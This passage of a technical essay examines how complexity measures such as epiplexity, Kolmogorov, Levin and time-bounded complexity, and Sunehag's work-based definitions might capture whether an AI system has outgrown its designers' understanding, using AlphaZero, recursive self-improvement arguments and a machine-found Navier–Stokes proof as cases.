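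This estimator needs only ordinary training, or even just the loss curve from an earlier run, but it is not rigorous. Both message lengths are upper limits on the shortest possible ones, so their difference need not be an upper limit on the true difference. The subtraction also depends on symmetry of information, the rule that the complexity of two objects together equals the complexity of one plus that of the other given the first. This rule holds for plain K to within a small error. *One-Way Functions and Polynomial Time Dimension* (2024) credits Luc Longpré and Sarah Mocas with proving that it fails for time-bounded complexity if one-way functions exist. For example, an observer who has seen two large primes can easily predict their product, but one who sees the product first must factor it to predict the primes. So even if a program as short as the estimate exists, it may be too slow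 for the observer.

In *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) partly justify the subtraction. They prove that the difference is, on average, an upper limit on a description length of the trained weights, provided the network ends up fitting its training labels almost perfectly. Large language models usually finish training with a substantial loss on every token, so this condition does not describe them well.

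The second estimator, requential coding, is rigorous in the sense that it produces a real code for a network with a known running time. A teacher network trains on real data, and a student network trains on samples that match the teacher's predictions. At each step, the student generates a numbered list of candidate samples, using pseudorandom numbers that the receiver can reproduce. The sender accepts one candidate by a rule that gives accepted samples the same probabilities as samples drawn from the teacher. The sender then transmits the candidate's position in the list, and the student trains on it. The receiver can use the position to regenerate the sample and train an identical student, without seeing the teacher or the real data.

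If the two networks agree, almost any candidate will do and the message is only a few bits long. Otherwise its length is about the KL divergence, a standard measure of the distance between two sets of probabilities. The length of the code for the final student is therefore approximately

Σ KL(teacherᵢ ‖ studentᵢ)

which is roughly the area between the two networks' loss curves. The sender does not pay for unpredictable details in the data, because the student needs only a typical sample, not a particular one.

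*Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) estimates that computing the requential code length takes about 2.33 times the arithmetic of ordinary training and twice the memory, if the teacher is the same size as the student. Finzi and colleagues found the method typically 2 to 10 times slower than the prequential one, because sampling from the teacher takes time. Using the code to send a network could take far longer than computing its length, since the number of candidates per message grows exponentially with the KL divergence. Prequential estimates are usually several times higher than requential ones, but the two tend to rank data sets in a similar order. The researchers therefore recommend the faster prequential method for rough rankings and the more rigorous requential method for accurate figures.

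Even the rigorous code describes the student, which only approximates the teacher. Obtaining the code requires running the training, so a safety team cannot apply it to a finished file of weights. Qiu and colleagues note that the code length can only grow during training, even if the network later forgets what it learned. The length of a valid code is an upper limit on the total of epiplexity and time-bounded entropy, but not on epiplexity alone, because a better model might divide the total differently.

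Qiu and colleagues found that, among networks that reached the same loss, the larger ones had shorter codes, so file size is a poor guide to how much information a network contains. *Compositional Objectives* (2026) points out that neither estimator naturally gives a signal for each batch of training data that takes little compute, so developers would still find it hard to train a system directly for low epiplexity.

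### From data to AI systems

Finzi and colleagues defined epiplexity for data, mainly to help people choose training sets. Applying it to an AI system is an inference that goes beyond their work. A finished system is a single string, not a source of data, so the natural choice for X is the system's behaviour on inputs from its normal use. The designers are the observer, and T is the computing they can use to predict what the system will do. Since they can see the inputs, they would use conditional epiplexity, in which the model receives each input and gives probabilities only for the response.

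This differs from the epiplexity of the system's training data, which measures how much the system could learn from that data rather than how much its designers would need to know to predict the system. If a system learned a great deal from a library and then answered "yes" to every question, its training data would have high epiplexity but its behaviour would have almost none.

High epiplexity in this sense would mean that the behaviour has many regularities, and that a model the designers could run would capture them but would be long. An example is a program that calculates tax from 50,000 unrelated rules. Anyone with the rule book can predict each result quickly, though nobody could remember the whole book. High epiplexity would usually mean that designers have a lot to learn. It would be a barrier only if they had no feasible way to discover the model, as with a secret key.

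High time-bounded entropy would mean that much of a system's behaviour remains unpredictable even with the best model the designers could run. For example, a program might shuffle cards with a new secret seed each time. Each order of 52 cards takes about 226 bits to specify, and no such model reduces that. But the best model is tiny, because it only has to give every order the same probability. The designers understand the program completely and could prove that it never deals the same card twice. High time-bounded entropy therefore rules out predicting individual actions, but not explaining the system or verifying some of its properties. It can come from real chance, a hidden seed or a calculation too long for the designers to repeat, and the measure does not distinguish between these causes.

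The definition and the estimators can disagree about such a system. Suppose the card program used one secret key for every shuffle and changed only a counter. Over a thousand shuffles, a model containing the key would save about 226,000 bits, so by the definition the key would count towards epiplexity, and time-bounded entropy would be close to zero. A network trained on the shuffles would never learn the key, so either estimator would measure almost pure noise.

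Both measures are averages, so they can miss rare behaviour. Suppose a system does something dangerous once in a billion interactions, and each record covers a million interactions. If the rule behind this behaviour takes 1,000 bits to describe and saves 10,000 bits whenever the behaviour occurs, the average saving is 10 bits per record. This is less than the 1,000 bits needed to describe the rule, so the best model leaves it out, and the behaviour adds about 10 bits to time-bounded entropy.

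The designers also differ from a neural network as observers. Both estimators measure what a network learns from examples, whereas people can read source code, run experiments and draw on what they already know. A rule that a network needs millions of examples to learn may be obvious to the person who wrote it, and people may never understand some patterns that a network learns easily.

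## Measures relative to what the designers already know

An experienced engineer and a new recruit can need very different amounts of work to answer the same question about the same source code file. A measure calculated from the file alone can't explain this difference, because its value is the same for both people. On this view, how well a system is understood depends on who is studying it and how much time they have, so determining whether it has outgrown its designers requires measuring the designers too.

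### Conditional complexity and the training code

The simplest relative measure is K(x|y), where x is the AI system and y is everything its designers know. It equals the amount of information the system adds to what the designers already know, up to small terms. This follows from the symmetry of information, which Bédard calls the chain rule.

For a closed system, the starting program and the number of steps it has run are enough to specify its current state. Much the same is true of a language model if its designers kept the code, the data and the seeds of all pseudorandom numbers, and if their hardware repeats every calculation exactly. Running the training again would then give the same weights. In that case K(x|y), the length of the shortest program that produces the weights x from the designers' records y, is a few hundred bits at most, even though the weights take up trillions of bits.

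K(x|y) stays that low whether the designers can explain all of the model's decisions or none of them. Suppose a rival company stole the weights but not the data. K(x|y) might be billions of bits for its engineers, yet they could run the same experiments on the model and might come to understand it as well as the designers do.

Adding a deadline does not fix the measure. A short deadline rules out repeating the training, but the designers can still copy the finished weights from disk at once. The measure has to count the work of answering questions about the system, such as what it will do with a given input, because designers need those answers rather than another copy of the file.

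### Work, hints and stored knowledge

Sunehag, who works at Google DeepMind, builds his framework around tasks. Someone first fixes a task, a level of performance that counts as success and a rule for counting work. A party, which could be a program or a team of people, starts from a state r, which is everything it has stored. It may also receive a hint p of at most λ bits. The least work is then

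w_r(λ) = min { work(r, p) : |p| ≤ λ and the party succeeds }

Work-bounded complexity fixes the work instead and looks for the shortest hint that is enough:

K_r(w) = min { λ : w_r(λ) ≤ w }

Grasp is the set of performance levels the party can reach at each work budget when λ is fixed. Sunehag similarly says that a party knows how to do a task, relative to a budget, if the least work it needs for the task is within that budget.

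Depth from state r is the least work a party in that state must do to produce an acceptable answer, given a hint at most s bits longer than the shortest program for such an answer. The shortest program is defined relative to a fixed reference machine, so what the party learns can change how much work it must do but not how long the hint may be. If the party is the reference machine with nothing stored, and only one answer is acceptable, the definition reduces to Bennett's logical depth.

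Sunehag illustrates these quantities with a search. A checking program accepts exactly one string of n bits, and the party has to find it. The party's method is to try every string that begins with the hint, in order, until the checker accepts one. In the worst case the right string comes last, and

w_r(λ) = 2ⁿ⁻λ tests, for λ up to n

For n = 40, the party needs 2⁴⁰ (about 1.1 × 10¹²) tests without a hint. A hint that gives the first 10 bits leaves 2³⁰ (about 1.07 × 10⁹) tests. At a thousand tests a second, the hint cuts the search from 35 years to 12 days. If the party can run at most a million tests, it needs a 21-bit hint, so K_r(1,000,000) = 21.

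Plain conditional complexity does not count the time needed to find the target, which doubles with every extra bit. A short program can try every string against the checker, so the complexity of the target given the checker never exceeds a small constant, however long the target is.

The numbers depend on the party's method as well as the problem. Someone who read the checking program might find the target written inside it and need no search. The 10 bits save the same number of tests wherever they come from, but they count as help if a colleague supplies them during the task, and as part of the party's state, something it has learned, if the party stored them after earlier work.

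The definitions assume the best possible hint, which causes a problem that epiplexity also has. If a secret 256-bit key determines an AI system's choices, a 256-bit hint is enough to predict them all. With that allowance, designers would count as understanding the system very well, even if they could never work it out themselves. One remedy is to set λ to zero. Another is to count the search for the hint as part of the work, as Sunehag does for programs that look for their own hints.

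### Keeping up with a changing system

These definitions can make precise the common claim that a system has outgrown its designers' understanding. A system has outgrown its designers on a question they need to answer, such as why it refused a loan, if the least work it would take them to answer it exceeds the time they have. This can be true for one question and not for another. It can also change while the system stays the same, because the designers may gain relevant knowledge or lose a colleague who had it.

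One of Sunehag's examples shows that a task can keep getting deeper without getting harder for people who keep up. A string grows by one bit at each stage, and a party has to report whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even. A party that starts from nothing at each stage takes n + 1 steps at stage n, because it has to read the whole string. A party that remembers its last answer and its place in the string needs two steps. Over a thousand stages, the first party takes 501,500 steps and the second takes 2,000.

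More generally, let D be the work a task would take from the original starting point, and let S be the work saved by earlier results. The party has to do D − S, so the next task is easier than the last only if S grows by more than D.

Sunehag applies this to expertise and the reuse of software, but it also applies to designers who follow a self-improving system from version to version. D is then the work a complete newcomer would need to do to answer a question about the latest version, and it may rise without limit. The designers fall behind only if D − S rises past their budget. If each update leaves most of what they know still true, S can rise with D, but a single complete rewrite could bring S close to zero.

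Even then the gap might be temporary. Acquisition depth, another of Sunehag's measures, is the depth of the task of gaining a required ability. In his example, a manager must match 20 workers to 20 roles, each with exactly one suitable worker, by trying one worker in one role at a time. In the worst case this takes 190 trials. Once the manager has a list of the matches, filling any role takes one step. If five workers leave and five new ones take over their roles in an unknown order, finding the new matches may take another 10 trials.

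Designers who cannot answer a question today may be able to answer it easily after a year of research. "Outgrown" describes a lasting condition only if the acquisition depth is also more than they can manage. That is much harder to show, because a lower limit on the work needed has to hold for every possible way of succeeding, while a single success is enough to prove that some amount of work suffices.

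The result also depends on who counts as the designers. If they use AI tools to analyse the system, someone has to decide whether the tools count as part of the team or as outside help. A team with its tools might answer every question in minutes even though none of its human members could answer one unaided. A single score also can't always rank two teams. Sunehag says that one party's grasp dominates another's if the first can reach every level the second reaches with no more work. Neither team dominates if one is quicker with routine questions and the other with rare failures.

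Some barriers, however, are the same for everyone. No efficient observer without the key can predict the output of a secure generator, whatever else they know. Sunehag also proves that a single test, fixed in advance, can have ever higher levels such that, for any system in a large family and any work budget, all sufficiently high levels require more work than the budget allows. The test lists the answers that the systems could give within certain limits and accepts only other answers. This construction is deliberately awkward, and nothing suggests that ordinary questions about an AI system are like it.

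### When improvement makes further improvement easier

Sunehag uses the same ideas to define recursive self-improvement. Here the task is to produce a better system. A system shows positive recursive gain if it helps build a successor that is better at this task than it was. The successor must either need less work for a comparable improvement or achieve a larger one with the same resources. Recursive self-improvement requires such gains to continue over a chain of successors.

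The word "comparable" matters, since a fixed score can become easier to reach simply because the system is already close to it. A system that scores 89, for example, needs only a small improvement to reach 90. Sunehag therefore judges each improvement against the system that produced it.

If each generation in a chain of systems only makes the same-sized improvement with less work than the one before, the gains must eventually end. Suppose the first system needs 1,000 steps. Work comes in whole steps and every successful run takes at least one, so there can be at most 999 reductions. If every generation saved a tenth of the remaining work, even a task of 10²⁰ steps would reach the limit within about 440 generations. A longer chain has to aim for larger improvements, change the amount of outside help or achieve more within the same budget.

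A search program that organises its data as it works meets the criterion for a while. To find a word in an unsorted catalogue, it splits the entries into groups and keeps those it did not need, so later searches can start from them. Each round makes two more words quick to find and takes less work than the round before. If someone undoes the first split made in a round, the next round takes as much work as that one did, which shows that the saving came from the program's own earlier work.

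Anyone can understand this program, so recursive self-improvement does not by itself mean that designers stop understanding their system. The criterion measures how well the system understands the task of improving itself, which is separate from how well people understand the system.

Fast progress does not prove recursive gain either. Sunehag points out that advances can come sooner even while each takes more total work, if more people and machines contribute. The software site GitHub recorded 7.38 billion saved code changes in September 2026, more than five times as many as a year earlier. Sunehag recommends counting human hours and machine operations separately, because AI agents can reduce the first while increasing the second. Designers could then understand each version better because they have more time to study it, or less well because they do less of the work themselves.

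### Understanding as compression or as saved work

So far, understanding has meant the ability to get answers with little effort. Another philosophical account of understanding is much closer to Kolmogorov complexity. In *Understanding as Compression*, Wilkenfeld argues that a person understands something better the more useful information they can generate about it from a small, accurate mental representation. He models this account on the two-part code.

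His main example is a student who memorised a long proof in logic, word for word, to save time in an exam. If he had forgotten one step, he could not have continued. An experienced logician remembers only the main idea and the rules of the system, and can work out the rest.

Sunehag instead judges an explanation by whether it saves people work on related problems. In *Understanding the Progress of Science*, McCoy similarly treats problem-solving as a way to measure how well scientists understand.

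The student with the memorised proof scores low on both accounts, but the accounts differ on large tables of answers. Someone who has memorised thousands of worked answers has compressed nothing, but may solve a wide range of problems with very little effort. This earns credit on Sunehag's measure and hardly any on Wilkenfeld's. The rules of chess, by contrast, are a very short representation from which a whole endgame table follows, but no person could derive the table from them. Wilkenfeld can exclude this example because he requires a process that people can carry out in their heads, though he sets no limit on how long it may take.

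Wilkenfeld also argues that scientists who rely on computers can understand a theory without doing its calculations, because they know what kind of result to expect and how to set up the problem. But someone who knows only which button starts the program understands very little. Designers who can only rerun the training code are in that position, so K(x|y) also fails as a measure of their understanding on his account.

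For a safety team, saved work is the more practical standard. A bulky manual that gave answers in minutes would help more than a compact theory that took a year to apply to each decision. Compression has an advantage when new cases arise. Sunehag notes that a method that saves work on known problems may fail on the next one. Wilkenfeld argues that a short description is less likely to fit accidents in the data and so is a better guide to new cases. *Compressing Graphs* combines compression with another tradition by treating a person's understanding as a compressible network of connected points.

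### A proof that came before its explanation

OpenAI's computer-checked proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, released on 8 September 2026, is a real case to compare with these accounts. According to Sunehag, the agents used about 130 billion output tokens to find it. Terence Tao objected to solutions of this kind on the grounds that mathematicians pursue such problems mainly to develop understanding.

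The first results to use the theorem came within a day. In *Singular Forces on the Whole Space*, Chi and Cao (2026) proved that forces that make a fluid's motion break down lie arbitrarily close to any smooth force, under certain ways of measuring closeness, and found exactly where this stops being true. They did this by replacing part of the ordinary flow with OpenAI's breakdown solution.

This is reuse, but it is weak evidence of understanding. Someone can insert a finished part without knowing why it works, much as a programmer can call a library function without reading its code. A related paper, *Density of Forces Producing Navier–Stokes Blowup* (2026), also states that OpenAI's GPT Astra helped develop and check its arguments. The theorem clearly reduced the combined work of people and AI, but it is less clear how much it reduced the work of the people alone.

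Better evidence came 80 days after the release, when Lei and Ren (2026) gave a self-contained proof of the same result in *A Simplified Proof of Finite-time Blowup of Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing*. OpenAI's proof summed an infinite series of corrections, which Lei and Ren replaced with a finite construction. They also found a different flow for the outer region, which made three stages of the original proof unnecessary. By restarting their solution close to the moment of breakdown and rescaling it, they proved that breakdown can occur with an arbitrarily small force if the fluid is already moving at the start.

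By Wilkenfeld's standard this is a gain in understanding, because the same theorem now follows from less. It also meets part of Sunehag's standard, since the new result took only a short additional argument. Understanding the theorem took less work after those 80 days, so Tao's objection seems right about the moment of release but too pessimistic about what could follow, at least when the proof is public.

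A proof is an unusually favourable case, though, because it consists of explicit steps that a reader can inspect, and mathematicians are trained to simplify proofs. A neural network's weights are not laid out in steps like these.

### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

The best direct evidence on neural networks comes from chess. AlphaZero, a program from DeepMind, taught itself to play far better than any person. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues searched AlphaZero's network for ideas that were new to people, then tried to teach them to four of the world's best players.

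The researchers began with positions in which two late versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. In each, they compared the line of play AlphaZero chose with lines it had considered and rejected. They defined a "concept" as a pattern of network activity that was stronger all along the chosen line than along the rejected ones. The method favours patterns that involve few of the network's units.

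To filter the concepts, the researchers then trained an early version of AlphaZero on examples of each one, and kept the concept only if this student improved on new examples. They used a student that had chosen the same move as the final version less than 20% of the time. This filter removed 97.6% of the concepts. On those that remained, after 50 passes through a small set of examples, the student reached a level that had taken AlphaZero between 10,000 and 250,000 rounds of training by self-play. A final filter removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts because positions from human games could account for them at least as well as positions from AlphaZero's games.

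*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study, names the four grandmasters, who included Vladimir Kramnik and Gukesh Dommaraju. Each player worked on three or four concepts in three stages, with four puzzles per concept at each stage. They first solved puzzles without help, then saw AlphaZero's preferred lines for the same puzzles with no explanation in words, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

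| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 |

The share of correct answers rose from 25% to 47%. Scores improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. In Sunehag's terms, the players' grasp seems to have increased, because they did better on new problems without hints.

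In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further, to tempt the opponent into advancing a pawn, and then retreated it to the grandmaster's square. The pawn's advance weakened the opposing king enough that AlphaZero could give up its queen several moves later and still stand better. The player who studied this concept solved none of four puzzles beforehand and two of four afterwards. Another player found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle about giving up material for space, but missed the corresponding move after the teaching stage.

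The evidence is only suggestive. No comparison group practised on other positions, so some of the improvement may have come from practice. Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept and acknowledge that the first stages may have prompted the players to look for strange moves. They report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12. But the eight gains, three ties and two losses add up to a net gain of 11 puzzles, for which the usual formula gives a standard error of at least 0.3. That would put the average gain less than three standard errors from zero, instead of seven.

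The study also cannot show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn, because the researchers discarded nearly all the concepts they found before any person saw them. Nobody can yet say exactly what the taught concepts are. Schut and colleagues describe one as using an opponent's weaknesses to serve long-term plans, but warn that their descriptions may not capture it fully. If the players did learn these concepts, they learned them from examples, and neither they nor the researchers could state them as a short rule. That counts as understanding if the test is whether it saves work. Whether it counts as compression depends on what the players stored in memory, which their scores do not measure.

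Other work suggests that AlphaZero's network has much in common with human thinking. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* found that researchers could accurately read many human chess concepts from the network's activity, although AlphaZero had never seen a human game. Many became readable at about the same point in training, when AlphaZero's knowledge of openings was developing rapidly. A concept can be readable from a network without affecting its play, so in the 2023 version of their paper, Schut and colleagues tested whether some known human concepts did affect it. When they strengthened a concept's pattern inside the network, AlphaZero solved more of the puzzles that required that concept.

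## Does the measure rise when a system improves without new data?

AlphaZero started with only the rules of chess and improved by playing against itself, so it is a good test of whether a complexity measure rises with ability without new data. A short proof shows that plain Kolmogorov complexity fails this test for every closed system.

### The bound

Suppose a closed system produces a series of versions P₁, P₂, P₃ and so on, each of which prints the next. A short program can reproduce any of them. It stores the number n and the shortest description of P₁, runs P₁ to get P₂, runs P₂ to get P₃, and stops when it has Pₙ. It needs K(P₁) bits for the first version, log₂ n for the number, about 2 log₂ log₂ n to mark where the number ends, and a constant c for the loop:

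K(Pₙ) ≤ K(P₁) + log₂ n + 2 log₂ log₂ n + c

The trillionth version can therefore be at most about 51 bits more complex than the first, plus the constant.

The growth is so small because the loop repeats the same instruction, to run a program and keep what it prints, and the description has to include that instruction only once. Any one version can be more complex than its predecessor by a constant, and a trillion such constants would add up to a great deal if the description had to repeat the instruction for each version.

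If all the versions differ, the log₂ n term is unavoidable for most of them. There are too few short programs to single out each one, so at least half of the first n versions take about log₂ n bits to specify, even given P₁. But those bits only record a version's position in the series. The bound also allows complexity to fall, as it would if a version replaced itself with a string of zeros.

### Two arguments against self-improvement

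Some people have concluded from this bound that self-improvement must be very limited or even impossible. *Is there a model for RSI?* (Mahoney, 2008) lists arguments for and against recursive self-improvement (RSI). One argument against it is that a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, cannot output a machine of greater algorithmic complexity. Another is that an agent able to build or reliably test a smarter agent would already be that smart. One argument for it is that about 10⁷ bits of genetic information produced brains that can learn 10⁹ bits.

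Later that year Mahoney drafted a paper with exact definitions, which Yampolskiy summarises. A goal is a function that gives every output a score. A program has that goal if extra running time never lowers its score and eventually raises it. Roughly, one program improves on another if it has the same goal and scores higher in the same time. An RSI program prints a successor that improves on it, the successor prints a better one, and so on without end. Mahoney proves that the complexity of the nth program grows no faster than log n. According to Yampolskiy, this implies that such a system could gain very little knowledge in practice.

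Some trivial programs meet these definitions. Suppose the goal is to print a large number. Given time t, the ith program prints t + i, and its successor is the same program with i + 1 in place of i. Each version prints a larger number than the last in the same time, but only a stored number changes. In an exchange that Denis (2008) quotes in *A model of RSI*, Mahoney calls his own example "rather trivial" and concedes that his definitions do not distinguish a program that rewrites itself from any program whose output would improve with more time. He still wants to reserve the term "self-improvement" for systems that use no outside information after they start. Denis prefers to define it as solving problems with less time and memory, neither of which affects K.

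The Twitter user atroyn went further and argued that recursive self-improvement is impossible. *Contra Anton on Kolmogorov complexity and recursive self improvement*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, quotes the argument, which has five steps:

1. Intelligence is the ability to predict the world correctly from the available information.
2. Every program that makes predictions has a Kolmogorov complexity.
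3. A more intelligent program predicts more of the world, so it must be more complex than a less intelligent one.
4. To improve itself, a program would have to print a program more complex than itself.
5. No program can do that.

The last step is correct apart from the small terms in the bound. The argument fails at step 3, which assumes that a better predictor must be more complex. Yampolskiy makes the same assumption in passing when he asks whether a system can invent "a more capable and so a more complex system".

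### Better predictors can be simpler

The LessWrong post answers step 3 with the example of an ideal reasoner, which starts from very general expectations and updates them correctly as evidence comes in. A fairly short program can specify such a reasoner, or at least a computable approximation to it. A flawed reasoner makes particular mistakes in particular situations, and an exact description has to include them all. The flawed reasoner can therefore be almost arbitrarily complex, even though it predicts worse than the ideal one.

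A commenter on the post gives a more familiar case. One program predicts the path of a ball thrown on the Moon by drawing straight lines between a hundred recorded points. Another uses a parabola, which depends only on the ball's starting position, its starting velocity and the Moon's gravity. If each of the 200 recorded coordinates contains 10 bits of random measurement error, compression probably can't reduce the table of points much below 2,000 bits. The parabola needs five numbers, or 160 bits at 32 bits each, plus a short formula. It also predicts better and still works beyond the last recorded point.

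To support step 3, atroyn treats a program's complexity as the minimum that its level of intelligence requires. Some commenters point out that a weaker version of the step then holds. If a program is the shortest one that predicts to a certain standard, no better predictor can be shorter, because it would meet that standard too. But most programs are not the shortest at their level, and a first version written by people is unlikely to be, so it can improve a great deal without any increase in K. Even the shortest program might make its predictions by building and running better programs, which most people would call self-improvement.

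Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, had criticised the same assumption in 2008. He imagines a 400-bit program that simulates a whole universe, in which life evolves, invents science and spreads between galaxies. Everything this civilisation ever learns still has a complexity of about 400 bits, plus a few bits to specify when to stop the simulation. The programmer's brain takes far more than 400 bits to specify, yet the civilisation would be much more powerful than the programmer.

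In another of his examples, a program runs an artificial evolution with 10⁴⁴ organisms and prints the winner. The winner is hardly more complex than the rules of the competition. A few million random changes would raise its complexity enormously but would be far more likely to ruin it than improve it.

Yudkowsky also notes that one planet can have a higher K than the universe that contains it, because a program that outputs only that planet has to specify which one. A file inside an AI system can likewise have a higher K than the whole system, but only slightly, because specifying the file's position and length in a memory of 10¹⁸ bits takes at most about 120 bits.

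Closed systems face limits. A system that can decide whether each program up to a given size halts must itself have a complexity of about that size, and Legg's theorem sets a similar limit for general predictors. Yudkowsky objects to inferring the converse, that raising a system's complexity would help it solve more problems. He also doubts that outside data would improve a system's mathematics much. With enough memory, a closed system could write out every series of observations it might receive, and its reaction to each, while becoming hardly more complex.

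The other argument on Mahoney's list, that an agent able to build a smarter one is already that smart, is true if the agent has unlimited time but can fail under a time limit. Yampolskiy puts the argument as a proof by contradiction. Suppose a program cannot solve a problem, rewrites itself, and then solves it. The rewriting was part of the solution, so the original program could solve the problem. If asked for a chess move, AlphaZero's training code could train a network for nine hours and then play as well as that network. In a match at one minute per move, it would lose on time before making its first move.

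Von Neumann did not mean program length when he conjectured that machines above a critical size can build successors more complex than themselves, so his conjecture need not contradict the bound. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, quote his description of complexity as "the potentiality to do things". They suggest that K might stand in for this potentiality in some settings, but do not assume that K gives a single scale for language models. Their threshold depends on whether a system can form, access and use a sufficiently complete description of itself.

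### Nine hours of self-play

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes how AlphaZero learned. Its neural network takes a chess position and returns a probability for each move and an estimate of the final result. To choose a move in training, the program runs a search of 800 simulated continuations from the position, guided by the network. After each game, training adjusts the network to predict the actual result more accurately and to bring its move probabilities closer to the search results. The improved network then guides the search in later games.

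AlphaZero's chess training took nine hours and 44 million games. About 5,000 of Google's AI chips, called TPUs, played the games, while 64 newer TPUs trained the network in 700,000 steps of 4,096 positions each. After four hours, or 300,000 steps, AlphaZero was stronger than Stockfish, a world-champion chess program. The fully trained version played Stockfish 100 times at one minute per move, winning 28 games and drawing 72. It examined 80,000 positions a second, while Stockfish examined 70 million.

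AlphaZero began with random weights and added random noise to its search so that it would try new moves. It therefore counts as a closed system only if these random numbers came from a generator with a stored seed and the chips could repeat the whole run exactly. Silver and colleagues do not say whether either condition was met.

They also don't give the network's size, so this estimate assumes the same design as the 20-block network of AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's earlier Go program. Each block has two layers of 256 × 256 × 9 weights, so the 20 blocks have 23.6 million weights, and the input and output layers bring the total to about 25 million. At 32 bits per weight, the file has 800 million bits. The estimate also assumes that the training code, including the rules of chess and all the arithmetic routines, takes a million bits.

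One can estimate the computing from the number of positions, using the method in OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, which counts a multiplication and an addition as two operations. The network applies most of its weights at each of the 64 squares, so evaluating a position takes about 3.2 × 10⁹ operations. If games averaged 100 moves, counting both sides, self-play required about 3.5 × 10¹² evaluations, or about 10²² operations. Adjusting the weights took far less computing.

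Published figures vary. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, lists 1.1 × 10²⁰ operations for AlphaZero, but this figure seems to leave out the self-play. A calculation in the discussion of *"AI and Compute" trend isn't predictive of what is happening* gives about 2 × 10²³ for AlphaGo Zero. A figure of 10²³ for AlphaZero's chess run is therefore generous.

Levin complexity adds the logarithm of the running time to the length of the program. For the trained network,

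Kt ≤ 1,000,000 + log₂(10²³) + c ≈ 1,000,076 + c

All the computing that took AlphaZero from beginner to stronger than Stockfish adds only about 76 bits to the limit on Kt, or 67 using Epoch AI's figure. If the reference machine needed a million steps for each of AlphaZero's operations, that would add another 20 bits. Between the first training step and the last, the limit rises by about 20 bits, and only a little more than one of those comes after AlphaZero overtook Stockfish.

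### AlphaZero and four other files

The table compares the trained network with its training code and with three other files of 800 million bits. The first holds coin flips. The second is the output of the pseudorandom generator from the earlier example, which has 10,000 bits of code and a 256-bit seed and takes ten steps to produce each bit. The third is a network trained for equally long with scrambled rewards: a pseudorandom result replaces every win, draw and loss, including those the search reaches in its simulations. The million bits assumed for the training code are enough to include this change.

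The short time limit for K^t is 10¹² steps, and each of AlphaZero's operations counts as one step. The significance level for depth and sophistication is two million bits. At that level, the training code counts as a near-shortest program for the network, but a literal copy of the weights does not.

Entries marked ≤ are upper bounds, and the true values may be far lower. Entries with a question mark are conjectures. The unmarked entries for the random file are proved, in the sense that all but a tiny share of files that size have roughly these values. The unmarked entries for playing strength are reported results. All values leave out small constants and depend on the assumed sizes.

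| File | K (bits) | Kt (bits) | K^t, short limit (bits) | Depth (steps) | Sophistication (bits) | Playing strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training code | ≤ 1 million | ≤ 1 million + 20 | ≤ 1 million | ≤ 10⁶ | ≤ 100 | Random play before training |
| Trained network | ≤ 1 million | ≤ 1 million + 76 | Hundreds of millions? | ≤ 10²³; above 10¹²? | ≤ 100 | 28 wins, 72 draws, no losses against Stockfish |
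| Random file | 800 million | 800 million + 30 | 800 million | About 10⁹ | ≤ 100 | None? |
| Pseudorandom output | ≤ 10,256 | ≤ 10,289 | ≤ 10,256 | ≤ 10¹⁰ | ≤ 100 | None? |
| Network trained on scrambled rewards | ≤ 1 million | ≤ 1 million + 76 | Hundreds of millions? | ≤ 10²³; above 10¹²? | ≤ 100 | None? |

By plain K, the random file is at least 800 times as complex as the network that beat Stockfish. K also hardly increases if AlphaZero learns more games. Silver and colleagues used the same method to train separate networks for chess, Go and shogi (a Japanese relative of chess). *Learning to Play* (2026) describes AlphaZero as the first program to show that one design could be both general and strong. Yet the three trained networks together are hardly more complex than the training code and the rules of the three games. Conditional complexity is no better, because it is close to zero given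 the code and the seed.

Finzi and colleagues use AlphaZero to introduce their theory. They think it is clearly wrong to say that AlphaZero learned almost nothing, although both Shannon's information theory and algorithmic information theory seem to imply this. The measures are still correct for the quantity they define. The training code already determines every weight, so an observer with unlimited time would gain almost nothing from the finished network.

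Sophistication is low for all five files, as it is for any string whose depth is within practical reach. For the trained network, a good enough model is the set of all strings that programs of up to a million bits print within 10²³ steps. Describing this set takes only the two limits and a short routine.

K^t is the only program-length measure in the table that probably rises a great deal, but the rise probably comes too early, within the first few training steps, while the network still plays almost at random. Before training, a fast program can generate the starting weights from the seed, so K^t is at most a million bits. A single training step takes about 4 × 10¹³ operations, more than the whole time limit, so a program can't regenerate the weights by repeating the training. After that early jump, K^t can't rise much further, because a literal copy of the weights keeps it at or below about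 800 million bits. A longer time limit would only postpone the jump. Computational depth, the difference between K^t and K, would jump at the same moment.

Logical depth matches the system's improvement better, since its upper limit rises in proportion to the computation done. If training has no shortcut, the network's depth keeps growing through all nine hours. Nobody has proved that there is no shortcut, so the lower figure for depth in the table is a conjecture.

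### Work without skill

The network trained on scrambled rewards shows why even depth is not enough. Its training used the same code and amount of computing as the real AlphaZero's, so the same bounds on K, Kt, depth and sophistication apply to both. But the results it learned from were unrelated to the play that led to them, so it should not have learned how to win.

These matching bounds do not prove that the two networks have equal complexity. Nobody appears to have run this experiment. AlphaZero's training rule includes a penalty on large weights. Without a useful training signal to counteract it, the penalty might shrink the weights towards values that a fast program could describe, and the depth would then be low. Scrambling the weights at every step, as in the earlier example of the string of zeros, would probably keep the file deep without improving the network's chess.

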